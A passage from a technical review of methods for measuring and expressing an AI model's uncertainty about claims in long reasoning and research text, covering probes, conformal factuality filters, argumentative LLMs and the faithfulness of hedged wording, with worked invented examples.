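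Counting sentences could provide most of what the probe contributed, but the activations still added some information. Giving the probe's score to the text classifier raised its AUROC by 0.03–0.04. After the researchers removed the influence of trace length, difficulty and three other variables, the probe alone still scored 0.73 and 0.72.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) give a more extreme example in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. Their probe told deductive, inductive and abductive questions apart with 100% accuracy, but each type came from a different dataset. When they removed dataset, number of answer options and response length from the activations, accuracy fell to chance. This shows that the original 100% was no evidence of separate kinds of reasoning inside the model. It doesn't prove the title's claim that the probe read only format, because the dataset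 determined the type of reasoning exactly, so removing information about the dataset also removed information about the reasoning.

Finding the failing step was harder still. The probes were compared with a rule that uses only the trace's length and always picks a step a fixed fraction of the way through. With a fraction of 0.75, for example, it would pick step 15 of a trace whose last step is 20. For the 4B model, the rule came within two steps of the failing step in 46.9% of derailed traces. A probe trained specifically to find that step averaged 46.3% and did worse than the rule in all ten training runs. For the 8B model, the only probe tested scored at most 43%, against 50% for the rule. No single probe beat the rule, but an average of five probes beat it by 2.6 percentage points under one of two training settings.

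This result might understate what activations contain, for two reasons. First, the labels come from only a few continuations. If one continuation in five would succeed, eight independent attempts all fail about 17% of the time, which makes a recoverable step look unrecoverable. Estimates of which step failed are therefore noisy, even though a program can check every final answer. Second, the probes read activations from the wrong place in many traces. For about half of them, the reading for the final step came from an earlier step.

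Running the continuations works better but takes more computation. A search that checked an average of 6.6 points per trace came within two steps of the labelled step 80% of the time. But it used the same stored continuations that produced the labels, so its score isn't comparable with the probes' scores.

### Better results on a different question

Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *ReProbe*, report more success with individual steps. They trained an uncertainty head to judge whether each step of a solution is correct. This is the same kind of small attached network that *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question* used for claims. The head reads each token's activations from every layer, averages the results over the step and outputs a probability. It has fewer than 10 million parameters, and the underlying model stays unchanged.

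The training labels came from a language model with access to the correct final answer. In one version, the model that wrote the solutions labelled its own steps, and this worked at least as well as using a larger model. DeepSeek-R1 labelled the test steps with about 90–95% accuracy against human labels.

The table shows how well different scores identified the wrong steps in solutions by Qwen3-8B, measured by the area under the precision–recall curve (PR-AUC), which suits rare errors. A perfect PR-AUC is 1. Random guessing gives a PR-AUC roughly equal to the share of steps that are wrong, rather than the 0.5 it gives for AUROC, so these figures are not comparable with AUROC.

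| Score | Mathematics | Planning and general questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.129 | 0.368 | 0.278 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.182 | 0.409 | 0.324 |
| Best untrained score (token probabilities) | 0.174 | 0.418 | 0.326 |
| Best process reward model | 0.514 | 0.595 | 0.565 |
| Best uncertainty head | 0.498 | 0.667 | 0.604 |

A *process reward model* is a separate language model trained to grade steps by reading them. The best ones have about 750 times as many parameters as the head. The head roughly matched them on mathematics and beat them in other subjects. Both had been trained to grade mathematics, but the head had a slight advantage in unfamiliar subjects because it could use the solving model's own activations. Combining the two improved results on mathematics a little further.

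The head also worked on the free-form traces of reasoning models, with each sentence treated as a step. For Qwen3-32B, it scored 0.585 overall, slightly below the best reward model's 0.613.

Of the material in these tests, proofs are probably the closest to a written argument, and the results on them were much weaker. The best head scored 0.281, compared with 0.153 for random guessing. Using the best head to choose among five or ten attempts at each problem raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy only from 59.8% to 62.8%, while perfect choices would have raised it to 72.1%.

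These findings are compatible with those of Subhnil and colleagues, who asked whether the model can still recover after a step, whereas Ni and colleagues asked whether the step is correct. A model may make an arithmetic slip and fix it two lines later. It may also fail because it chose a valid method that it can't carry through, even though the step where it chose that method contains no error.

The tests also involve different kinds of ranking. Finding the failing step means choosing among the steps of a single trace. With PR-AUC over many solutions, a head can also score higher by recognising which problems are hard, as with pooled AUROC in SALT. Ni and colleagues did not compare the head with a rule based on a step's position, so it's unclear how much of the head's success would remain within one solution.

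They found that the last token had the most influence on the head's score in about 40% of steps, and that this token was often a full stop. This may help explain the failure to locate steps, because the probes of Subhnil and colleagues often read a token some distance before the end of a step and so could have missed much of the signal.

### What carries over to a research argument

Like research text, these tasks are long, and in some of them later claims depend on earlier ones. In a mathematical solution, for example, a line can be wrong because an earlier one is. In SALT, only the logic task has units that follow from earlier units. Combining the confidences of dependent claims into one figure requires a formal treatment of that dependence.

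The measurement (2) is the closest match in the invented argument because its two error rates are exact numbers. The warnings about ranking and copying apply to it directly.

The other claims resemble the test items less closely. The evidence for the explanation (3) may be real but weak, whereas a matrix entry is either right or wrong. The prediction (4) is also vague, because "the same improvement" could mean six percentage points or a 15% relative reduction in errors. None of the computed tasks has a category for overstated claims.

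The method for finding a failing step would not work either, because it needs a known right answer. Researchers could cut the invented argument off after the measurement and have the model continue it twenty times, but they could count only how often it reached the same recommendation. If all twenty continuations advised removing duplicates, that would show that the model was committed to the advice by then, but the advice could still be bad.

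## Guarantees and combined confidence when claims depend on each other

A conclusion usually needs several claims to hold at once, so a reader with a score for each claim still has to combine them. Take a four-step case for removing duplicate documents before training a large model, with invented confidences:

| Step | Confidence |
|---|---|
| (a) The experiment counted arithmetic errors correctly | 0.95 |
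| (b) The fall in errors was not chance | 0.90 |
| (c) Removing the duplicates caused the fall | 0.70 |
| (d) What helps the small model also helps the large one | 0.80 |

### The chance that every step holds

The general rule multiplies conditional probabilities, where the bar means "given that":

P(all four) = P(a) × P(b | a) × P(c | a, b) × P(d | a, b, c)

The combined confidence is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80, or about 0.48, if each figure in the table already assumes that the earlier steps hold or if the steps are independent.

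If the figures are instead separate estimates, each made without assuming anything about the other steps, they fix only a range. All four steps can't hold more often than the weakest one does, so the answer is at most 0.70. The chances of failure are 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, and the chance that at least one step fails is at most their sum, 0.65. The answer is therefore at least 0.35. In general:

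max(0, 1 − Σ(1 − pᵢ)) ≤ P(all steps hold) ≤ min pᵢ

The probability that the whole chain holds is 0.35 if no two steps ever fail together, and 0.70 if the other steps fail only when (c) does. Steps that share a source of error, such as a wrong result file, tend to fail together. For given confidences in the individual steps, this makes the whole chain *more* likely to hold, because the failures are concentrated in fewer cases.

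The range soon becomes too wide to be useful. For twenty steps with a confidence of 0.95 each, the product is 0.36, but the bounds are 0 and 0.95. A program that multiplies confidences should therefore ask for each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps hold. Resampling scores are not conditional on the earlier steps, since they count how often a claim appears across all the new answers. Small calibration errors also build up. If every figure in the table were too high by 0.05, the true product would be 0.37.

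Asking a model for the probability of the whole chain is not a reliable alternative. Freedman and Toni (2025), in *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, tested whether models' stated probabilities follow basic rules of probability. They used 517 claims of uncertain truth, each with a negation, a more specific version and a more general one. A more specific claim can't be more probable than the original, but the seven models gave it a lower probability in only 58% of pairs on average. (Ties counted as failures although they break no rule, so this result somewhat overstates the problem.) The probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 10 points in 72% of cases, and in 59% for GPT-4o. Newer models may do better, but "all four steps hold" is a more specific claim than any single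 step, and the tested models were weakest at this kind of judgement.

Even a correct figure of 0.48 is the probability that every step holds, not that the conclusion is true. The conclusion here is that removing duplicates will reduce the large model's arithmetic errors. If step (b) fails, the small model's improvement was luck, but removing duplicates could still help the large one. The full calculation is:

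P(conclusion) = P(conclusion | all hold) × 0.48 + P(conclusion | some step fails) × 0.52

Suppose all the steps hold with probability 0.48, and the conclusion is certain if they do and 40% likely otherwise. The conclusion's probability is then 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.40 ≈ 0.69. The 40% depends on how plausible the conclusion is without this argument, which the scores for the steps don't measure. A low probability for the chain therefore means that the argument gives weak support, but the conclusion may still be likely.

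### Filtering with a guarantee

With labelled examples, we can control the chance that every claim holds without knowing how the claims depend on one another. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) delete claims that score below a threshold. They set the threshold using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that guarantees a chosen error rate on similar new cases.

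The method starts with n texts in which someone has marked every claim as true or false. For each text, a program finds the lowest threshold that removes all the errors:

rᵢ = the lowest t at which every claim scoring t or more in text i is true

It then sorts these thresholds and uses the k-th smallest on new texts, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and α is the error rate that the user accepts. Here are invented results for nine labelled texts:

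| Text | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score of any false claim | none | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

For α = 0.2, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-smallest threshold, from text H, is just above 0.70. With the earlier scores for the invented argument about duplicates, the filter would keep the citation (0.95) and the measurement (0.9) and delete the explanation (0.5) and the prediction (0.3). For α = 0.1, the threshold rises to just above 0.90 and only the citation remains. For α = 0.05, k is 10, which is more than the number of labelled texts, so the program must delete everything. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 labelled texts, and a 99% guarantee requires at least 99.

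The guarantee is:

P(every remaining claim in a new text is true) ≥ 1 − α

The proof ranks the new text together with the nine labelled ones by safe threshold. If the new text is statistically indistinguishable from the others, its threshold is equally likely to take any of the ten places. With probability 8/10 it is among the lowest eight, and then the chosen threshold is high enough to remove all the new text's errors. If there are no ties, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1), so the filter is not needlessly strict.

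This proof doesn't require the steps to be independent, because the labelled texts already show which errors occur together. It doesn't require good scores either. Random scores would give the same guarantee, but the filter would have to delete far more true claims.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's answers to 50 biography prompts, 50 search questions and 50 mathematics problems. Without filtering, 25–30% of the biographies contained no false claim. Filtering raised this to about 80% but removed around half of the claims. In mathematics, it raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points and removed about 10% of the claims.

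The promised rate is an average over many possible sets of labelled texts. When the researchers repeatedly split their examples in half, using one half to set the threshold and the other to test it, the share of error-free texts had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits. Someone who labels one small set and aims for 80% could easily get 71% or 89%.

The guarantee also depends on the labeller's standard of correctness. Mohri and Hashimoto counted subjective claims as correct. Under that rule, the recommendation (5) might count as correct even if the advice was bad. If an automatic fact-checker supplies the labels, the guarantee covers only whether that fact-checker would accept the claims.

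A filter can meet its target by deleting every claim, because an empty text contains no errors. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tested the filter on questions that require evidence from several documents. With stricter targets, more answers were fully supported, but fewer claims remained and, in some settings, many answers were empty. A guaranteed rate therefore means little unless the developer also reports how much text the filter kept.

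### Keeping the premises of what remains

Deleting claims one at a time can remove a step that later steps need. Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality*, give an example from a problem about points on a straight line. The model's solution calculates the slope in two ways, sets the results equal and solves for an unknown. The ordinary filter correctly removed two false steps at the end. It also removed the second slope calculation but kept the line that began "Setting these equal". Every remaining line was true, but a reader could no longer tell where the equation came from.

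They therefore set a stricter standard, *coherent factuality*. A list of claims meets it if each claim is deducible from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. To apply this standard, a model draws a *deducibility graph*, with an arrow from each claim to those that rest on it. The filter then works as follows:

1. Give each claim a risk, which is 1 minus its confidence.
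2. For each possible limit on risk, keep the claims within the limit, then delete any claim that has lost one of its premises.
3. In each labelled text, find the lowest limit at which the remaining claims fail the standard.
4. Choose the limit for new texts from these results, as in ordinary conformal filtering.

Suppose the first four claims in the invented argument have risks of 0.05, 0.10, 0.50 and 0.70, and the recommendation (5) has a risk of 0.20 because most new answers repeat it. In a simple graph, the explanation (3) and the prediction (4) both depend on the measurement (2), and the recommendation depends on the prediction.

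| Limit on risk | Claims kept one by one | Claims kept with their premises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1, 2 | 1, 2 |
| 0.20 | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2 |
| 0.50 | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 0.70 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

The recommendation now returns only when the filter also accepts the prediction it needs.

A second version of the filter averages each claim's own risk with the median risk of its descendants, the claims that follow from it. A premise with a risk of 0.6 whose descendants have a median risk of 0.2 would get 0.4. This helped in mathematics when the target was strict, but it could be dangerous in a report built on a false premise. Later claims that the model invented to fit the premise could make the premise look safer, whereas Fan and colleagues' method would make those later claims look more doubtful.

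### Results on mathematics, and who draws the graph

Rubin-Toles and colleagues reused GPT-4's answers to the mathematics problems from the earlier study and had GPT-4o draw the graphs. When the filter kept close to 80% of the claims, 90% of answers met the stricter standard, and when it kept nearly 90%, 85% did. The ordinary filter missed its targets under this standard. A plain chain, in which every step depends on all the steps before it, usually kept fewer claims than GPT-4o's graphs. It did better on a second set of word problems, where the reasoning was probably more sequential.

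A filter can keep most of an answer's claims and still remove the conclusion, because the conclusion depends on so many other claims. With a 90% target, only 64% of the error-free answers still contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter.

The remaining steps can still help a model solve the problem. GPT's original error rate on the problems was 28%. When it completed solutions from the steps that survived a 95% target, its error rate fell to 10% with the coherent filter and 26% with the ordinary one. With a 90% target, the rates were about 11% and 17%.

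All of this relies on a model to draw the graph, but a bad graph does not always break the guarantee. If people judge directly whether each set of remaining claims is coherent, the promised minimum rate holds with any graph, and a poor graph mainly causes good claims to be removed. Judging whole sets takes a lot of labelling. An alternative that needs less is to have people judge each claim assuming its premises in the graph are true, but this works only if the graph contains the right premises.

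GPT-4o's first ten graphs all met the researchers' definition and differed from hand-drawn ones by an average of 1.8 edits. Four of ten graphs from Llama-3.1-70B met it, with an average difference of 10.7 edits. But GPT-4o had trouble with longer answers containing many claims, as Pirozelli and colleagues' system did with longer texts.

Deducibility fits empirical research poorly. A prediction about large models is not deducible from one experiment on a small model, so a strict judge would reject (4) however well the experiment went. The graphs also rest on the assumption that a deducible claim stays deducible when someone adds more sound claims. This is reasonable in mathematics but not in empirical research, where a true objection, such as the earlier one about the share of arithmetic text, can weaken an explanation. A version for research would need to rate how strongly the premises support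 each claim and allow for evidence that weakens that support.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (Mo, Tan and Zhang, 2026) extends the approach to physics questions, but it gives two different scores for GPT-4 on the same test (43.5% and 45.8%), so its results are hard to rely on.

### A good average can hide a bad group

A guarantee that holds for texts overall can fail for a particular kind of text. Suppose 90% of the labelled texts answer factual questions and 10% explain causes. If the filter leaves 94% of the factual texts free of errors but only 54% of the causal ones, it meets a 90% target overall. Someone who uses it only for causal explanations will get errors in almost half of them.

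In *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, Liu and Wu (2025) found differences of this kind in biographies of 8,541 people written by two small models. They compared 77 overlapping groups, defined by attributes such as sex. The share of error-free biographies was close to the target overall, but for some combinations of model, score and target, it was off by about 0.1 on average within groups.

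Calibration had the same weakness. After ordinary rescaling, one model's average squared gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.00022 overall and 0.058 in the worst group, about 263 times as large. These correspond to typical gaps of about 1.5 percentage points overall and 24 in that group.

Liu and Wu fixed much of this by giving the rescaling method each person's group memberships. The typical gap in the worst group fell to about 8 points, so chance alone can't explain the original problem. For conformal filtering, one of their methods repeatedly finds the group furthest from the target, giving more weight to larger groups, and sets a new threshold for it. This also helped, but less than the calibration fix.

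These repairs work only for groups that someone has defined and labelled. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) aims for guarantees for each prompt. It generated 300 texts for each of eight categories because reliable estimates need several hundred per category. Labelling 300 biographies with another model is easy, but it would be very hard to find 300 causal explanations, from comparable experiments, that have already been settled as right or wrong.

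### Why new research questions are difficult

The proof of the guarantee requires *exchangeability*, which means shuffling the new text in among the labelled ones would not change the probabilities. In practice, the new question should come from the same pool as the old ones, and the model, its settings, the extractor and the scorer should all stay the same. A question on a topic that nobody has studied before almost certainly comes from outside that pool. Running the filter only on surprising results also breaks the first condition, because surprising results are more often wrong.

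In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the conditions fail by setting thresholds with labelled claims from GPT-4 and applying them to answers from Qwen3-4B. The share of error-free answers could fall below the target, with a marked drop in mathematics. Some scorers still met the target, but they deleted many more true claims and were not consistently reliable with other models.

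In a second test, they replaced some of the true claims with plausible false ones, written to resemble mistakes the model might make. The share of error-free answers fell sharply. Adding enough of these false claims to the labelled texts brought the share back up to the target but left many more answers empty, because the scorers could not tell the false claims from the true ones. A persuasive but wrong explanation in an AI-written report would pose the same problem.

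Changing a model's settings can be enough to break a conformal guarantee. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) studied multiple-choice questions, where conformal prediction returns a set of options that should contain the right answer 90% of the time. On a hard exam, the sets from eight small models contained the right answer 90.2% of the time on average when the settings matched those used to choose the threshold for including an option. When only the temperature (which controls how random a model's choices are) or the numerical precision changed afterward, the average fell to 63.9%. Other mismatches did little harm or made the sets too cautious. Claim filtering may react differently, but a developer should set the threshold again after any such change.

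A research prediction such as (4) gets a label only after someone has trained the larger models. By then, the developer has probably replaced the model that made the prediction, so the labels describe a system no longer in use.

### Weighing arguments for and against a claim

*Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) introduces *argumentative LLMs*, which judge a claim without requiring every premise to hold. A model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, and may then write arguments for and against each of those. Every argument gets a *base score* from 0 to 1, and a fixed rule combines the scores into a final strength for the claim. If the strength is above 0.5, the system judges the claim true.

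The usual rule, DF-QuAD, starts by combining the supporters' strengths into S = 1 − Π(1 − sᵢ) and the attackers' strengths into A in the same way. It then moves the base score b towards 1 or 0:

- If S ≥ A, strength = b + (1 − b)(S − A)
- If S < A, strength = b − b(A − S)

Suppose explanation (3), that the error rate fell because the model memorised less, has a base score of 0.5. The supporting argument, that small models readily memorise duplicates, scores 0.8. The attacking argument, that the remaining data contained a larger share of arithmetic, scores 0.6. The explanation's strength is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.60, so the system accepts it.

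Now suppose one argument attacks the supporting argument by claiming that few of the duplicates contained arithmetic (0.7), and another weakly supports it (0.2). The supporting argument's strength drops from 0.8 to 0.8 − 0.8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 0.40. If the argument attacking the explanation stays at 0.6, the explanation's strength also becomes 0.40, and the system rejects it.

This rule suits separate reasons for the same claim, but not premises that must all hold. If a program entered the four steps from the start of this section as four supporters, their combined support would be 1 − 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.30 × 0.20, or 0.9997, even though the chance that all four hold might be 0.48. The standard design avoids this by allowing only one supporter per argument. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a version that allows up to four, and a user of that version should first combine premises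 that must all hold into one argument. The final strength is not a probability, because the rule does not follow the laws of probability.

Because the base scores determine the verdict, the system can also be used to test confidence methods. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) compares four ways of scoring the arguments. *Direct prompting* asks the model for a number. The other three resample the argument and measure how much the new versions agree. They are semantic entropy, a simplified form of the LUQ score, and *eccentricity*, which measures how widely the versions spread.

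The comparison covered 36 combinations of three models, three sets of 500 claims with known answers, one or two layers of arguments, and two ways of setting the main claim's base score. Direct prompting was the most accurate method in 25 of them, including one tie, and was never significantly worse than the best method. LUQ was best or tied in 10. The table gives accuracy with the main claim's base score fixed at 0.5, averaged over the sets of claims and the number of layers.

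| Scoring method | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 60.5% | 63.9% | 68.8% |
| LUQ (simplified) | 58.3% | 55.3% | 58.8% |
| Semantic entropy | 57.1% | 51.6% | not tested |
| Eccentricity | 51.0% | 49.1% | 52.2% |

Several of these results are close to chance. When the researchers instead asked the model for the main claim's base score, GPT-4o mini reached 75.7% with direct prompting and 73.4% with LUQ. Much of the accuracy there probably came from the model's own rating of the claim, so the scoring of the arguments mattered less.

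Bouchard and colleagues found that resampling usually beat asking the model on biographies. It probably did worse here partly because a claim can have several good arguments. The test also put resampling at a disadvantage, because LUQ compared whole texts instead of sentences and converting the raw scores to a scale from 0 to 1 added noise. The researchers ran each combination only once, using small models.

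The test also doesn't check whether the scores for the arguments are right, only whether they lead to the right verdict on the main claim. There are often true arguments for a false claim, so a method that correctly gave one of them a high score could push the system towards the wrong verdict.

The clearest advantage of argumentative LLMs is that a reader can see and correct the reasoning. In Dejl and colleagues' system, a user who knows that the duplicates contained little arithmetic can add that objection or lower the supporting argument's score, and the program recalculates the result. However, the structure does not make a model's probabilities consistent. When Freedman and Toni used probabilities from argumentative LLMs, the more specific claim got a lower probability in only 58% of pairs, the same as with direct prompting.

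## Whether a model's wording matches its internal confidence

AI-written reports usually don't show confidence scores, so readers have to judge each claim by wording such as "because", "probably because" or "perhaps because". These words help only if they match the model's internal confidence. This match is called faithful calibration, and *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) introduced the usual way of measuring it.

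### A score for one claim and for a whole test

For a single claim, the score is:

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

*Decisiveness* is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim after reading only the answer. In the 2024 paper, internal confidence is the share of 20 new answers to the same question that do not contradict the claim. The score for a text is the average over its claims.

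Here are the earlier example confidences for the invented argument about duplicate documents, with invented decisiveness scores for a plain version and a hedged one:

| Claim | Internal confidence | Decisiveness, plain | Faithfulness | Decisiveness, hedged | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Cited result | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| (2) Own measurement | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
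| (3) Causal explanation | 0.50 | 1.00 ("because") | 0.50 | 0.70 ("probably because") | 0.80 |
| (4) Prediction | 0.30 | 1.00 ("will appear") | 0.30 | 0.40 ("may appear") | 0.90 |

Two small wording changes raise the average from 0.66 to 0.89. The calculation does not depend on whether the claims are true.

If faithfulness is averaged over all answers, a model that is usually confident can score well even if it always sounds certain. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten groups by internal confidence, average the faithfulness within each group, and give the ten averages equal weight. They call this score *conditional mean faithful generation*, or cMFG. A model that always sounds certain scores about 0.05 in the lowest-confidence group, 0.95 in the highest and 0.5 overall.

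Wording unrelated to a model's confidence can score well above 0.5, the baseline the 2024 paper uses for such wording. A model that called every claim "about even" would score 0.55 in the lowest and highest groups, 0.95 in the two middle ones and 0.75 overall. A cMFG of 0.7 is therefore weak evidence that the wording reflects the model's confidence, unless the two are also correlated.

Yona and colleagues tested five Gemini and GPT models on short factual questions. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged, and their cMFG was between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking them to hedge when uncertain raised the best scores to 0.70 for Gemini Ultra and 0.63 for GPT-4. Even in the best cases, decisiveness correlated only weakly with confidence, because the models often hedged high-confidence answers and stated low-confidence ones without hedging.

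### How people and judge models read a hedge

People broadly agree on how to rank hedging words by strength, but not on the probability each word conveys. In a study described in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), 94 people assigned probabilities to 14 expressions, and the typical probability rose steadily with the strength of the expression. But in a 1982 study cited in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), the middle half of readings for "likely" ran from 55% to 85%. So even if a model that is 70% confident chooses "likely", about half of its readers will misjudge its confidence by 15 percentage points or more.

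In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) review research in which "possible" covered probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common. They also read "possible" as more likely for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally prevalent.

Researchers can't ask people to rate how confident every sentence sounds, so they use another language model as a judge. They usually check the judge against a survey in which people gave probabilities for 18 phrases such as "highly likely" and "about even". *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) retested the original scoring method and reports a correlation of only 0.21 with the survey averages, compared with 0.67 for its own prompt. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin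 and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.88 with a newer judge. On longer passages, which are closer to research text, the correlations with human ratings were 0.68 for *MetaFaith* and 0.63 for the newer judge.

The 0.88 is probably too high, because four of the scored examples in the judge's prompt contain phrases from the survey and are scored at almost exactly the survey's averages for those phrases. One of these examples is also scored wrongly. It says there is little chance that anyone other than a named novelist directed a certain film, which implies that the novelist almost certainly did, but the prompt scores it 0.129, the figure for "little chance". A judge that learns from this example may score the phrase and ignore what the sentence claims.

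A judge's own opinion of a statement may also affect how it interprets a hedge. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models interpreted the same hedge differently depending on whether they believed the statement.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) compared model judges' scores with human ratings on 1,622 hedged sentences. GPT-5, using the 2024 scoring prompt, was typically off by about 17 points out of 100, while a small model trained on human ratings was off by about 7. The researchers had first removed ratings far from the average, so these errors are relative to a typical reader. Real readers differ from one another more than the remaining ratings do.

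### How far instructions help ordinary models

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten sets of questions on subjects such as trivia, mathematics and science. The models' average cMFG ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 when they were given no instruction about uncertainty. The researchers then tried four short instructions, one of which asked the model to convey its confidence "as a human would". The averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62 with the best instruction for each model and test. No single wording was clearly best. More elaborate techniques, including worked examples and personas, raised the score by at most about 0.08 over a basic instruction.

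MetaFaith introduces a method of the same name, which did better. Its system prompt tells the model that it is precisely aware of its own uncertainty. The most effective version also lists phrases with probabilities, such as "almost certain" (0.92) and "probable" (0.68). To find out which part mattered, the researchers tested the phrase list alone on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works. A second model wrote the prompts. The researchers tried two models in that role, and the table gives the better result.

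| Model | Basic instruction | Phrase list only | Phrase list and self-awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The phrase list accounts for between half and three-quarters of the improvement. The statement about self-awareness also helps, but it may only have made the models hedge more, so this gain does not show that they used their internal confidence.

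A model would also get the best score, 0.75, by calling everything "about even". With the simpler instructions, the correlation between average decisiveness and average confidence was statistically significant for only two of the 16 models. Human annotators preferred MetaFaith's answers to those from the basic instruction in 83% of comparisons, so they evidently found the new wording more useful. The reason would be easier to identify if the paper also reported the correlation under the new prompts.

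### Reasoning models, one step at a time

A long reasoning trace can look like evidence of careful thought, so its wording may affect how much people trust the answer. Gani and colleagues measured faithfulness at each step of such traces. They tested seven models with 7 to 671 billion parameters on competition mathematics (AIME), graduate-level science (SuperGPQA), law (LegalBench), multi-step reasoning about stories (MuSR) and very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam).

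They split each trace into steps at blank lines and had Gemini 2.5 Flash score how decisive each step was. They then estimated the model's internal confidence in three ways.

The first estimate, RCC, uses activations. It compares the activations in a step with those in the previous one to decide which token probabilities to count, and averages these into a local confidence qᵢ. It then mixes in the confidence so far:

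pᵢ = 0.4 × qᵢ + 0.6 × pᵢ₋₁

If the running confidence is 0.9 and the next step has a local confidence of 0.5, that step gets a confidence of 0.74. Early doubt or certainty therefore persists for several steps.

The second, DeepConf, uses only token probabilities. For each token, it takes the five most likely candidates, averages the negative natural logarithms of their probabilities, divides by 8 and caps the result at 1. The score is high when the top candidate has almost all the probability. If the top candidate has a probability of 96% and the other four have 1% each, the average is 3.7 and the score is 0.46. The researchers chose 8 to fit the range of values in their early trials, so the score is not a probability. Decisiveness is meant to be a probability, so subtracting the score from it gives a number that depends partly on the choice of 8.

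The third method adapts resampling. Two traces for the same problem may take different routes, so there is often no matching step to compare. Gani and colleagues therefore have the model continue ten times from the prompt and all the steps before the one being scored, for up to 200 tokens each time. A small model judges whether each continuation is consistent with the original step, and the confidence is the share judged consistent. To limit computation, they do this for at most 20 steps in each trace.

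This solves the matching problem, but like any resampling that keeps the earlier steps fixed, it hides early mistakes.

The main results cover QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. The last three columns give the average internal confidence under each estimate.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Activations | Token probabilities | Resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
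| AIME | 8B | 62.8% | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| AIME | 32B | 86.9% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| SuperGPQA | 8B | 40.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| SuperGPQA | 32B | 46.7% | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| LegalBench | 8B | 76.2% | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| LegalBench | 32B | 82.3% | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| MuSR | 8B | 63.9% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| MuSR | 32B | 65.3% | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
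| Humanity's Last Exam | 8B | 6.3% | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 32B | 11.2% | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.70 |

The 8B model sounded about as certain on Humanity's Last Exam, where it got 6% of the answers right, as it did on LegalBench, where it got 76% right. A reader could not have told from the tone of its reasoning that its answers on Humanity's Last Exam were nearly always wrong. The 68% decisiveness score is an average over all the steps, so it doesn't measure how sure the model was of its final answers. A trace can contain many sound steps and still end in a wrong answer.

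Gani and colleagues modified cMFG, a summary measure of faithfulness, because the models' confidence often stayed within a narrow range and left some of the ten confidence groups almost empty. Their version, cMFG*, averages only over the range of confidence that a model uses. With confidence estimated from activations, the 8B model averaged 0.77 and the 32B model 0.73. The averages were 0.78 and 0.76 with token probabilities, and 0.66 and 0.67 with resampling.

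These scores are higher than MetaFaith's, but the change also raises the scores of uninformative wording. Suppose a model's confidence is constant within each trace but ranges from 0.6 to 1.0 across traces. If the model always sounded 80% sure, its cMFG* would be 0.90. The researchers describe the faithfulness they found as moderate, which may overstate it.

### More hesitation without less confidence

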